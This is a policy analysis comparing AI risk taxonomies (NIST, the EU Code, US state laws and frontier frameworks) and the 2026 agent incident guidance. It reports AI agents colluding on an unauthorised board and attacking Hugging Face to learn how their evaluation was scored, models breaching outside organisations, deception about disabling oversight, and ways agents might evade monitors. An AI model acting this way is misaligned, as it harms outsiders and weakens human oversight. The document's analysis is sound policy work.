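This only works if someone can judge the forecasts. In July 2025 the chairs who drafted the safety chapter complained that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, and they called for a dedicated foresight unit. They also wanted the chapter reviewed regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. AI changes a lot in two years, so a list based on forecasts can go out of date between reviews as easily as one based on past harm.

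Companies also have an interest in the forecast, because a later date gives a developer more time before it must prepare stronger safeguards, while an earlier one may impress investors. A precautionary approach therefore needs outside checks as much as the evidence test does.

NIST warns against extrapolating from a few tests to what a system can do today, while the Code requires developers to extrapolate from trends in research and use to where they may lead. A developer could follow both by testing its current model thoroughly and projecting the trend from those results.

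### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, the evidence on loss of control came mainly from laboratories, but the attack on Hugging Face that July affected an outside company.

OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation at the time. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation was scored, rather than at stealing the answers.

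The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report. This delay matters as much as the break-in, because a developer can't stop agents if it doesn't know what they are doing.

Other evidence that year showed that Anthropic's models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, or roughly one for every six runs. This is not a rate for ordinary use, but it suggests that such behaviour is common enough for researchers to study systematically.

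### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Automated AI research is a less direct danger. Faster research isn't harmful in itself, but it could leave people less time to test each new model and prepare for its effects. It could also bring forward other risks on the list, such as cyberattacks.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude contributed. The company had also said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May.

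These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, including 30 days of writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes 3 days and the project takes 73. The project is then about 37% faster, although AI may have written nearly all the code. Even instant coding would leave 70 days of other work, so faster coding alone could not double the pace.

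People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now well out of date, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of current models. It is still a good reason to trust measured time over a company's impressions of its own productivity.

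There is now good evidence that AI does a growing share of AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that this has made progress dangerously fast.

### Do these findings meet NIST's own test?

A sceptic could object to treating the incidents as evidence for a new category. The companies were testing hacking ability, so it is hardly surprising that the agents hacked. Some of the test environments were faulty, and a properly isolated agent could not have reached anyone else's computers. Nobody has reported large-scale harm, and the companies regained control. Much of the information about the incidents also comes from the companies themselves.

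The objection about faulty setups is only partly convincing. A gap in the defences explains how an agent got out, but not why it then attacked a company outside its task. Businesses also misconfigure their systems all the time, so an agent that is safe only behind perfect defences would be a poor choice for a hospital.

NIST never required large-scale harm to list a risk. It asked for existing empirical evidence, and in 2024 it listed CBRN weapons based on studies that found minimal help from AI, although no chatbot is known to have helped anyone build such a weapon. The intrusions that developers have reported at several organisations more than meet NIST's standard, so it would be odd to leave them out.

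But the sceptic is right that these incidents are far from a permanent loss of human control. Agents that break into a company during a flawed test have shown that they can exceed their instructions and affect outsiders, but not that they could survive a determined effort to shut them down. NIST could therefore keep its evidence test and still add a category for harmful actions that agents take outside their assigned task. A category for AI systems that permanently escape human control would still rest largely on forecasts.

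Deception during testing falls in between. The laboratory evidence that Bengio and colleagues review, such as models' false statements about disabling oversight, is artificial, but so were many of the studies behind NIST's entry on biological weapons. The evidence would justify listing deception if NIST applied the test as loosely as it did in 2024.

### Jobs and the concentration of power

Lack of evidence is a weaker reason for leaving out effects on jobs than it may seem. NIST says that gaps in measurement make it hard to estimate the long-term or wide-reaching political, social and economic effects of generative AI. It also says there is no agreed method for estimating environmental impacts, yet it gives them their own category. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on jobs as mixed, so some evidence does exist.

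A better reason for the omission is that no single organisation can manage the labour market, though none can manage the climate either. An organisation can at least consider the effects of its own decisions. An insurer that replaces 200 claims handlers, for example, can decide how much notice to give them and whether to retrain some for other work.

Job losses can also undermine safeguards that NIST already recommends. NIST advises organisations to test their fallbacks, which may include manual processing, in case an outside supplier's AI fails. If the insurer has dismissed everyone who knew how to process a claim, it has no manual fallback. A risk category for jobs might help it notice this before making the redundancies, rather than when the AI fails.

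Concentration of power is harder to fit into either approach, though part of it is visible today. NIST describes the few foundation models that many organisations reuse as possible "bottlenecks", and advises customers to look out for contracts that would let a supplier arbitrarily cut off a critical service. That advice protects a customer from its supplier, but does not address whether a few companies or officials might gain too much influence over everyone else.

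That larger danger is mostly a forecast, but there is a good precautionary argument for taking it seriously. People who gain great power can use it to block later attempts to limit them, so by the time there is proof, it might be too late for anyone to act.

Testing a model before release is unlikely to help, though. A signatory that considered this risk under the Code would have a conflict of interest, because it would have to judge whether its own success was dangerous. Competition authorities and legislatures are better placed to judge this, and they can examine contracts, ownership and lobbying as well as the model.

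### Two early attempts to fill the gap

Researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, where Newman works, wrote their own profile for general-purpose AI and foundation models. They published the first version in November 2023, before NIST's profile, and an update in January 2025. Their profile uses the same four functions as NIST's framework, so an organisation can read the two side by side.

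The Berkeley profile is mainly for developers of large models and gives much more attention to severe risks, including deception and loss of control, than NIST's list does. It advises developers to set limits on unacceptable risk in advance and to release models in stages. The researchers showed that NIST's framework could accommodate these risks, so NIST seems to have left them out to limit the scope of its list, rather than because its method couldn't handle them. The profile has no official standing, and much of it would be of little use to a hospital that only buys AI.

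NIST drafted its own guidance on misuse, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). It released the first draft in July 2024, alongside the final Generative AI Profile, and the second in January 2025. A developer following the draft would first identify who might misuse a model and how, and plan how to manage that risk. It would then protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure it had dealt with the risk before release. After release, it would monitor for misuse and publish information about its safeguards.

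AI 800-1 resembles a frontier safety framework much more closely than the Profile does. But it covers deliberate misuse by people, such as making biological weapons, attacking computers or producing child sexual abuse material. NIST's twelve categories already include all of these. AI 800-1 adds detail on how to manage them but does not cover an agent that causes harm without anyone asking it to.

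### NIST's guidance on agents

NIST returned to misalignment in January 2026, about 18 months after the final Profile left it out of the list. In *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to its AI Safety Institute, asked the public about agents that process malicious data and agents built on tampered models. It also asked about agents that do harm with no attacker involved, for example by pursuing misaligned objectives or through specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its goal in a way its designers did not intend.

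FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that NIST's AI centre had already tested how easily attackers could hijack agents with hidden instructions. In February NIST started an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* says will prioritise industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. Most of this is about helping agents work together securely and has little to do with whether people could lose control of them.

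MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan that came out of a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST would update its general guidance on responding to cyber incidents. One part would cover security incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Participants warned that an AI agent's failure might unfold faster than people could respond.

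On 16 October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that a September executive order requires this term in official communications. The term does not imply that the systems are cleverer than people.

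The practices introduce the term "SI control incident". An agent causes one if it takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set on its task or on human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders among the examples. The practices also define a near miss.

The word "uninstructed" narrows the definition considerably. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, even though the agent's operator never wanted it. This helps investigators distinguish an agent that went wrong on its own from one that somebody tricked, though the difference may not matter much to a company whose data the agent leaked.

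The Hugging Face attack shows how much depends on the definition:

| Source | What has to happen | Does the attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST and its partners, October 2026 | An agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits | Yes, if nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face |
| The Code | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably, since the agents left their task and OpenAI took days to identify them |
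| The Report | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible | No, because OpenAI was able to regain control |

NIST and its partners have chosen the easiest of the three to observe. An investigator can compare an agent's logs with its instructions, but deciding whether people could still "reliably" direct a model takes more judgement.

The advice is much more specific than anything on this subject in the Profile. Developers should give agents only the access they need and route their network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should watch especially for ways an agent could copy a model's parameters or run a model unobserved. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that senior leaders should be satisfied with the level of risk before a training run or evaluation starts. Developers can place "canaries"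 (digital tripwires) in areas that an agent has no reason to enter.

Some of the practices address deception. According to the National Law Review, developers should assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the software monitoring it. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. Developers should also avoid retraining an agent in ways that make later misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, penalising the agent whenever a monitor catches it might reward it for avoiding the monitor instead of for staying within its task.

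The agencies aim this guidance mainly at organisations that train and test highly capable agents. Ordinary businesses may get more from the ten principles for managing agents' identities published on 27 October by NIST staff and a co-author from MITRE, a research organisation. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be temporary and easy to revoke, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that existing standards and technology do not yet fully meet every principle.

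None of this guidance is binding, but Frances Green, who wrote the National Law Review article and contributes to NIST's AI consortium, expects courts and others to use the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. The practices also do not address jobs or the concentration of power, and they cover securing AI research but not the risk that it might move too fast.

Supporters of the evidence test can point out that NIST produced detailed advice within three months of a serious incident. Supporters of precaution can reply that NIST had described deceptive AI systems in its own draft more than two years earlier, and that developers could have used such advice before their agents attacked anyone.

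## Whether the taxonomies are converging

NIST's 2026 guidance on agents addresses a subject that its twelve categories leave out and that the Code, the Report and most developers already covered. The lists are now closer on that subject, but lists can converge in several ways. They may use the same names for risks, define the risks and set limits in the same way, or require the same response when a model reaches a limit. Agreeing on names is easiest because it doesn't require anyone to change what they do.

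### The same names

In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw a consensus emerging on CBRN weapons, advanced cyber threats and autonomous behaviour, because all its members' frameworks covered at least two of the three. This is weak evidence of consensus, since two companies could each cover two of these subjects and have only one in common.

Evidence from outside the industry is stronger. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the state's frontier AI law, the legislature gives hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples of its concerns. It attributes these dangers to "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the Report's three headings.

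Some of the agreement arises because companies must satisfy several laws at once. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which developers can adapt, takes its four main risks from the Code and draws on METR's earlier comparison of the elements company policies share. In November 2025 METR added California's law as a basis, with a key showing which passages come from which law. The four risks stayed the same, and California's law mostly added procedures, such as reports on models that a company uses internally.

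The law also seems to be driving some of the change. OpenAI returned to the risk of manipulation in its governance framework, a document about the company's legal duties. The framework came out three months before the Commission began enforcing the AI Act, so new rules were probably a bigger reason for including manipulation than new evidence.

Chinese institutions use similar names for risks. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory published SafeWork-F1, a framework for frontier risks, and tested Chinese and Western models against it. The tests covered cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, autonomous AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. China's broader *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, includes weapons knowledge and loss of control, as well as effects on employment and people's dependence on humanlike AI.

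Harmful manipulation remains the main exception. Signatories of the Code must assess it, and the Shanghai researchers tested for it. But only three of the twelve company frameworks from 2025 included it, and California's lawmakers left it out.

### The same definitions

California defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the definition lists.

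Illinois and New York use the same term as California and closely follow its definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to those of California and New York. New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's list of incidents almost word for word.

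The EU's definitions are quite different. The table compares California's list with the Code's four specified risks.

| The Code's risk | Nearest part of California's definition | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a weapon | California leaves out accidents, and information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form |
| Cyber offence | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight | The Code also covers help for human attackers |
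| Loss of control | A model evades the control of its developer or user | California requires a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Harmful manipulation | None, apart from extortion or theft by deception that a model commits on its own | California leaves out political influence |

The Code's and California's definitions of cyber risk differ more than their names do. In an intrusion that an AI developer reported in November 2025, AI did most of the work and people intervened only at critical decisions. This fits the Code's description of a model enabling an attack, provided the attack is large and sophisticated enough. It may not fit California's definition, regardless of the damage, because a court could find that those people exercised meaningful oversight.

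In the attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, OpenAI's agents acted on their own, as California's definition requires, but nobody has reported damage close to the scale it specifies.

The limit also applies only to single incidents, so a model that contributes to 30 deaths in each of two unconnected attacks does not reach it, despite contributing to 60 deaths in total. The Code has no such rule. Its test is whether a harm can spread at scale, which may include many small incidents with a common cause.

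The laws also apply to different companies. The EU presumes that a model belongs to the most advanced class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while the California and Illinois laws set the threshold at 10²⁶. Both states reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore face the full safety chapter of the Code but only the lighter duties in California.

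### The same thresholds

OpenAI seems to have adopted the state laws' figures. Its governance framework uses the same 50 deaths and $1 billion, although California also counts serious injuries.

Thresholds for catastrophe vary widely elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an event counts as catastrophic in the UK's National Risk Register if it causes more than 1,000 deaths, twenty times California's threshold, or tens of billions of pounds of damage. Anthropic's policy is aimed at still larger disasters.

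METR's sample framework shows what a common set of thresholds might look like. As of August 2025, its tiers are examples that the Code does not prescribe.

| Risk | METR's example tier |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | The model can attack on its own for no more than human experts would cost. In tests, it solves half of the challenges that take a typical expert eight hours |
| CBRN | The model's guidance significantly improves a non-expert's chances of making, obtaining or using a chemical or biological weapon that could kill more than 100 people |
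| Loss of control: AI research | The model completes half of the machine learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or makes researchers more than twice as fast |
| Loss of control: sabotage | The model could sabotage safety-critical work inside an AI company |
| Harmful manipulation | None; a placeholder tells the developer to define one |

METR uses the Code's heading for CBRN but includes only chemical and biological weapons in the tier. It reasons that a radiological weapon would probably kill relatively few people, and that an AI model could not overcome the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusion shows that a framework can use the Code's name for a risk without setting a limit for half of it.

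METR also defines the weapons tier partly by what other companies have decided. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took precautions because their models might have reached an equivalent level. METR presumes that any model that performs similarly to these on biological tests has reached the tier, unless better evidence, such as a laboratory trial with novices, indicates otherwise.

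This makes companies easier to compare, because a developer can measure its new model against known ones. But if the first companies misjudged the danger, everyone who follows them will repeat the mistake. The 2025 trial of 153 novices was the kind of evidence METR had in mind, though its result was too uncertain to settle the question.

For AI research, METR and Anthropic both use a doubling, but METR's tier refers to how fast researchers work, while Anthropic's threshold refers to the overall pace of AI progress. If a model made researchers 2.5 times as fast, but a shortage of computing power limited the gain in overall progress to 50%, it would pass METR's tier and fall well short of Anthropic's threshold.

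The lack of tiers for manipulation matters most, because the Code requires measurable ones. METR had much less company practice to draw on for manipulation than for weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI has published no tier for it. The experiments with elite debaters show that researchers can measure persuasive skill, but there is no agreement on how much is too much.

### General standards for managing risk

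Developers' frameworks also differ from those in other industries, which suggests that developers are not converging on established practice. Under ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management in any organisation, an organisation first examines its circumstances and searches for risks, then analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable and treats it if necessary. Frontier frameworks cover the later steps in some detail but usually start from a few chosen catastrophes. Stelling's team scored twelve of them and found that no company had committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

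The Frontier Model Forum gives several reasons why methods from other industries do not transfer easily to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from records of component failures, but AI developers have no such records and rely largely on expert judgement. People can also use a general-purpose model for almost anything, unlike a power station, which has one purpose. Finally, AI developers must expect deliberate misuse as well as the unintended failures that aviation safety mostly deals with.

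These are good reasons for having few reliable probabilities, but they do not explain the lack of a systematic search, which a company can do without them. If anything, a technology with so many uses needs a wider search than a power station does.

California's law does little to close this gap. It requires large developers to describe how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices, but not to meet any particular standard. NIST's framework is an obvious candidate for a national standard, so a developer might cite it in a document that otherwise covers catastrophic risks.

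### The same consequences

The lists differ most in what happens when a model reaches a limit. The table applies to developers large enough to have the full duties under each law.

| Source | What the developer must do | Who sets the limit | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Withhold or restrict the model unless the risk is acceptable | The developer | The AI Office and, normally, independent evaluators |
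| California's SB 53 | Follow its own published framework | The developer | Reports to the state |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Follow its own published framework | The developer | Reports to the state and a yearly independent audit |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Add safeguards or halt, with exceptions | The developer | Mostly at the developer's discretion |
| Generative AI Profile | Nothing; NIST suggests actions | The organisation | None |

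Suppose a model reaches its developer's highest cyber tier a week before release. If the developer has signed the Code, it may not release the model while the risk is unacceptable. In California, whether it can release the model depends on the commitments in its own framework. Releasing the model could break the law if the framework calls for a delay, but the developer can go ahead after a review by senior managers if that is all the framework requires.

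The California law, as reproduced in AGORA, also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to ignore a promise, but the company can still withdraw it. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its original promise to pause, and a company covered by the law could do the same if it publicly justified the change.

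The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already converged in allowing the companies to do less if others did less. As of mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, OpenAI could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI first had to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. Anthropic had a similar provision, and Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

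Illinois has gone furthest among the states in checking whether companies do what they promise. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. In the text that the Illinois Senate passed, the audits start in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's payment to the result.

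The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether the developer's thresholds are strict enough, so a company could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

The rules on reporting incidents are more alike, though their deadlines differ. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois General Assembly's text sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Both texts also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. The deception must significantly increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke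 it.

California's law could also give federal guidance legal force. The state may designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers may then follow that document instead. The practices that NIST and its partners published in October 2026 include notifying the government of incidents, so the state might consider them. But it would have to decide whether voluntary advice could replace a legal deadline.

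### What federal policy could do to NIST's list

NIST wrote the Profile in response to Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. But in June 2026 NIST still recommended the Profile on its web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, as a way to identify the risks of generative AI.

The general framework that the Profile accompanies is less settled. According to a notice above the online text of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 tasked NIST with revising the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

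Progress has been slow. In February 2026, nine trade associations wrote to the Commerce Department, which was then preparing "targeted modifications" to the AI risk management framework. *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026) reports that they asked it to keep the framework's core structure, partly because companies had invested heavily in using it. In August NIST still described the revision as in progress, and it does not appear to have published a new version by December. Its online summary still included passages on inequitable outcomes, sustainability and harm to the planet.

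The instruction applies to the general framework, and NIST could leave the Profile unchanged. The Profile would then cover subjects that the framework no longer mentioned. Applying the same policy to the Profile would most directly affect three of the twelve categories.

| Subject to remove | Category most affected | What NIST could keep |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information Integrity | Records of where content came from; forged images used in fraud |
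| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Outputs that are too alike; poor performance for some groups, as a problem of accuracy |
| Climate change | Environmental Impacts | Energy use, without its link to emissions |

Confabulation is a less obvious case. NIST defines it by how a model goes wrong, so it could probably remain a category, but an invented fact becomes misinformation once people repeat it.

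NIST's list is advice for organisations on managing their own systems, and it doesn't give anyone the power to decide which claims are false. A government could abuse that power, so there is a reasonable argument for caution about misinformation in a federal standard. But a bank that receives a forged video of its chief executive has the same problem whatever NIST calls it, and the bank might be slower to notice if its checklist no longer included that problem.

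Removing the three categories would move NIST's list slightly closer to California's frontier list and slightly further from the EU's. Three of NIST's twelve categories (25%) have at least a partial match among the Code's specified risks. One of them, Information Integrity, which overlaps with harmful manipulation, would be removed, leaving two matches in nine categories (22%). California's definition has counterparts only for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Both would remain, so the share would rise from two in twelve (17%) to two in nine (22%) only because NIST's list would be shorter.

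The Action Plan has also led NIST to add frontier subjects. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October practices as progress on the plan's recommendation to include AI in incident response. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin, lists further work, including resources for model developers and a clearer division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users.

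Much of NIST's other new work concerns security. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* describes a draft from December 2025 with three focus areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The draft separates the first and third, which the Generative AI Profile combines under Information Security. It also proposes priorities from 1 to 3, which give users some guidance on what to do first that the twelve categories lack. NIST has therefore been refining the part of its list that overlaps most with the frontier lists, while the White House has asked it to remove subjects that are mostly absent from them.

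### A state law that relies on the Profile

A change to the Profile could have legal effects in Texas. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the Generative AI Profile or another recognised risk framework.

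The law refers to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so if NIST revised it, the standard for the defence would change without a vote in the Texas legislature. If NIST removed bias, intentional discrimination would still be illegal, but a company could meet the standard without looking for discrimination and would be less likely to discover a violation.

Texas's law gives the Profile more legal weight than its voluntary status suggests, but companies do not have to adopt it and can rely on an international standard for their defence instead. The defence also applies to the act's own prohibitions, which have little to do with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

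### Two tracks or one list

Two tracks of risk taxonomies may be forming, one for developers of frontier models and another for organisations that use AI. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier frameworks as an addition to a company's wider risk policies. California's legislators likewise wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

Banking offers the best evidence of a separate track for everyday use. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes a voluntary framework that a partnership led by the US Treasury completed in February 2026, with help from more than 100 financial institutions. The subjects of its 230 controls, which are grouped under NIST's four functions, include privacy, intellectual property and outside suppliers. None of these three matches a specified risk in the Code. A bank can start with a questionnaire about how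 far it has adopted AI, so a small bank with one chatbot need not apply the framework in the same way as an international bank with hundreds of systems.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has its own framework for examiners. OCC (2026) covers ordinary uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, and includes sections on privacy, data, suppliers and human oversight. It also proposes risk tiers to help examiners assess a bank's use of AI, whereas frontier developers base their tiers on what a model can do.

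One list could instead absorb the other. If federal policy removed social and environmental harms from NIST's guidance while NIST kept adding material on security and agents, the everyday list might shrink towards the frontier list. A broad list could also absorb the narrow one, as in China's governance framework, which covers both weapons and everyday harms. The EU's Code comes close to this breadth in its examples of possible risks, though not in its four compulsory risks.

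The two-track view fits the evidence better, mainly because banks and developers have different duties and can test for different risks. A bank must protect customers' data and comply with lending laws whatever NIST puts on its list. A single list could include both kinds of risk, but the two groups would still need different instructions.

The tracks are likely to overlap where agents are involved. Suppose a bank's agent sends $2 million to the wrong company without being told to. The loss is far below the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, so it would not count as a catastrophe. The agent's action could still fit NIST's definition of a control incident, and a bank examiner could reasonably ask who gave the agent access to the money. The developer should also want to know about the incident, because another customer may have given the same model access to a power grid.
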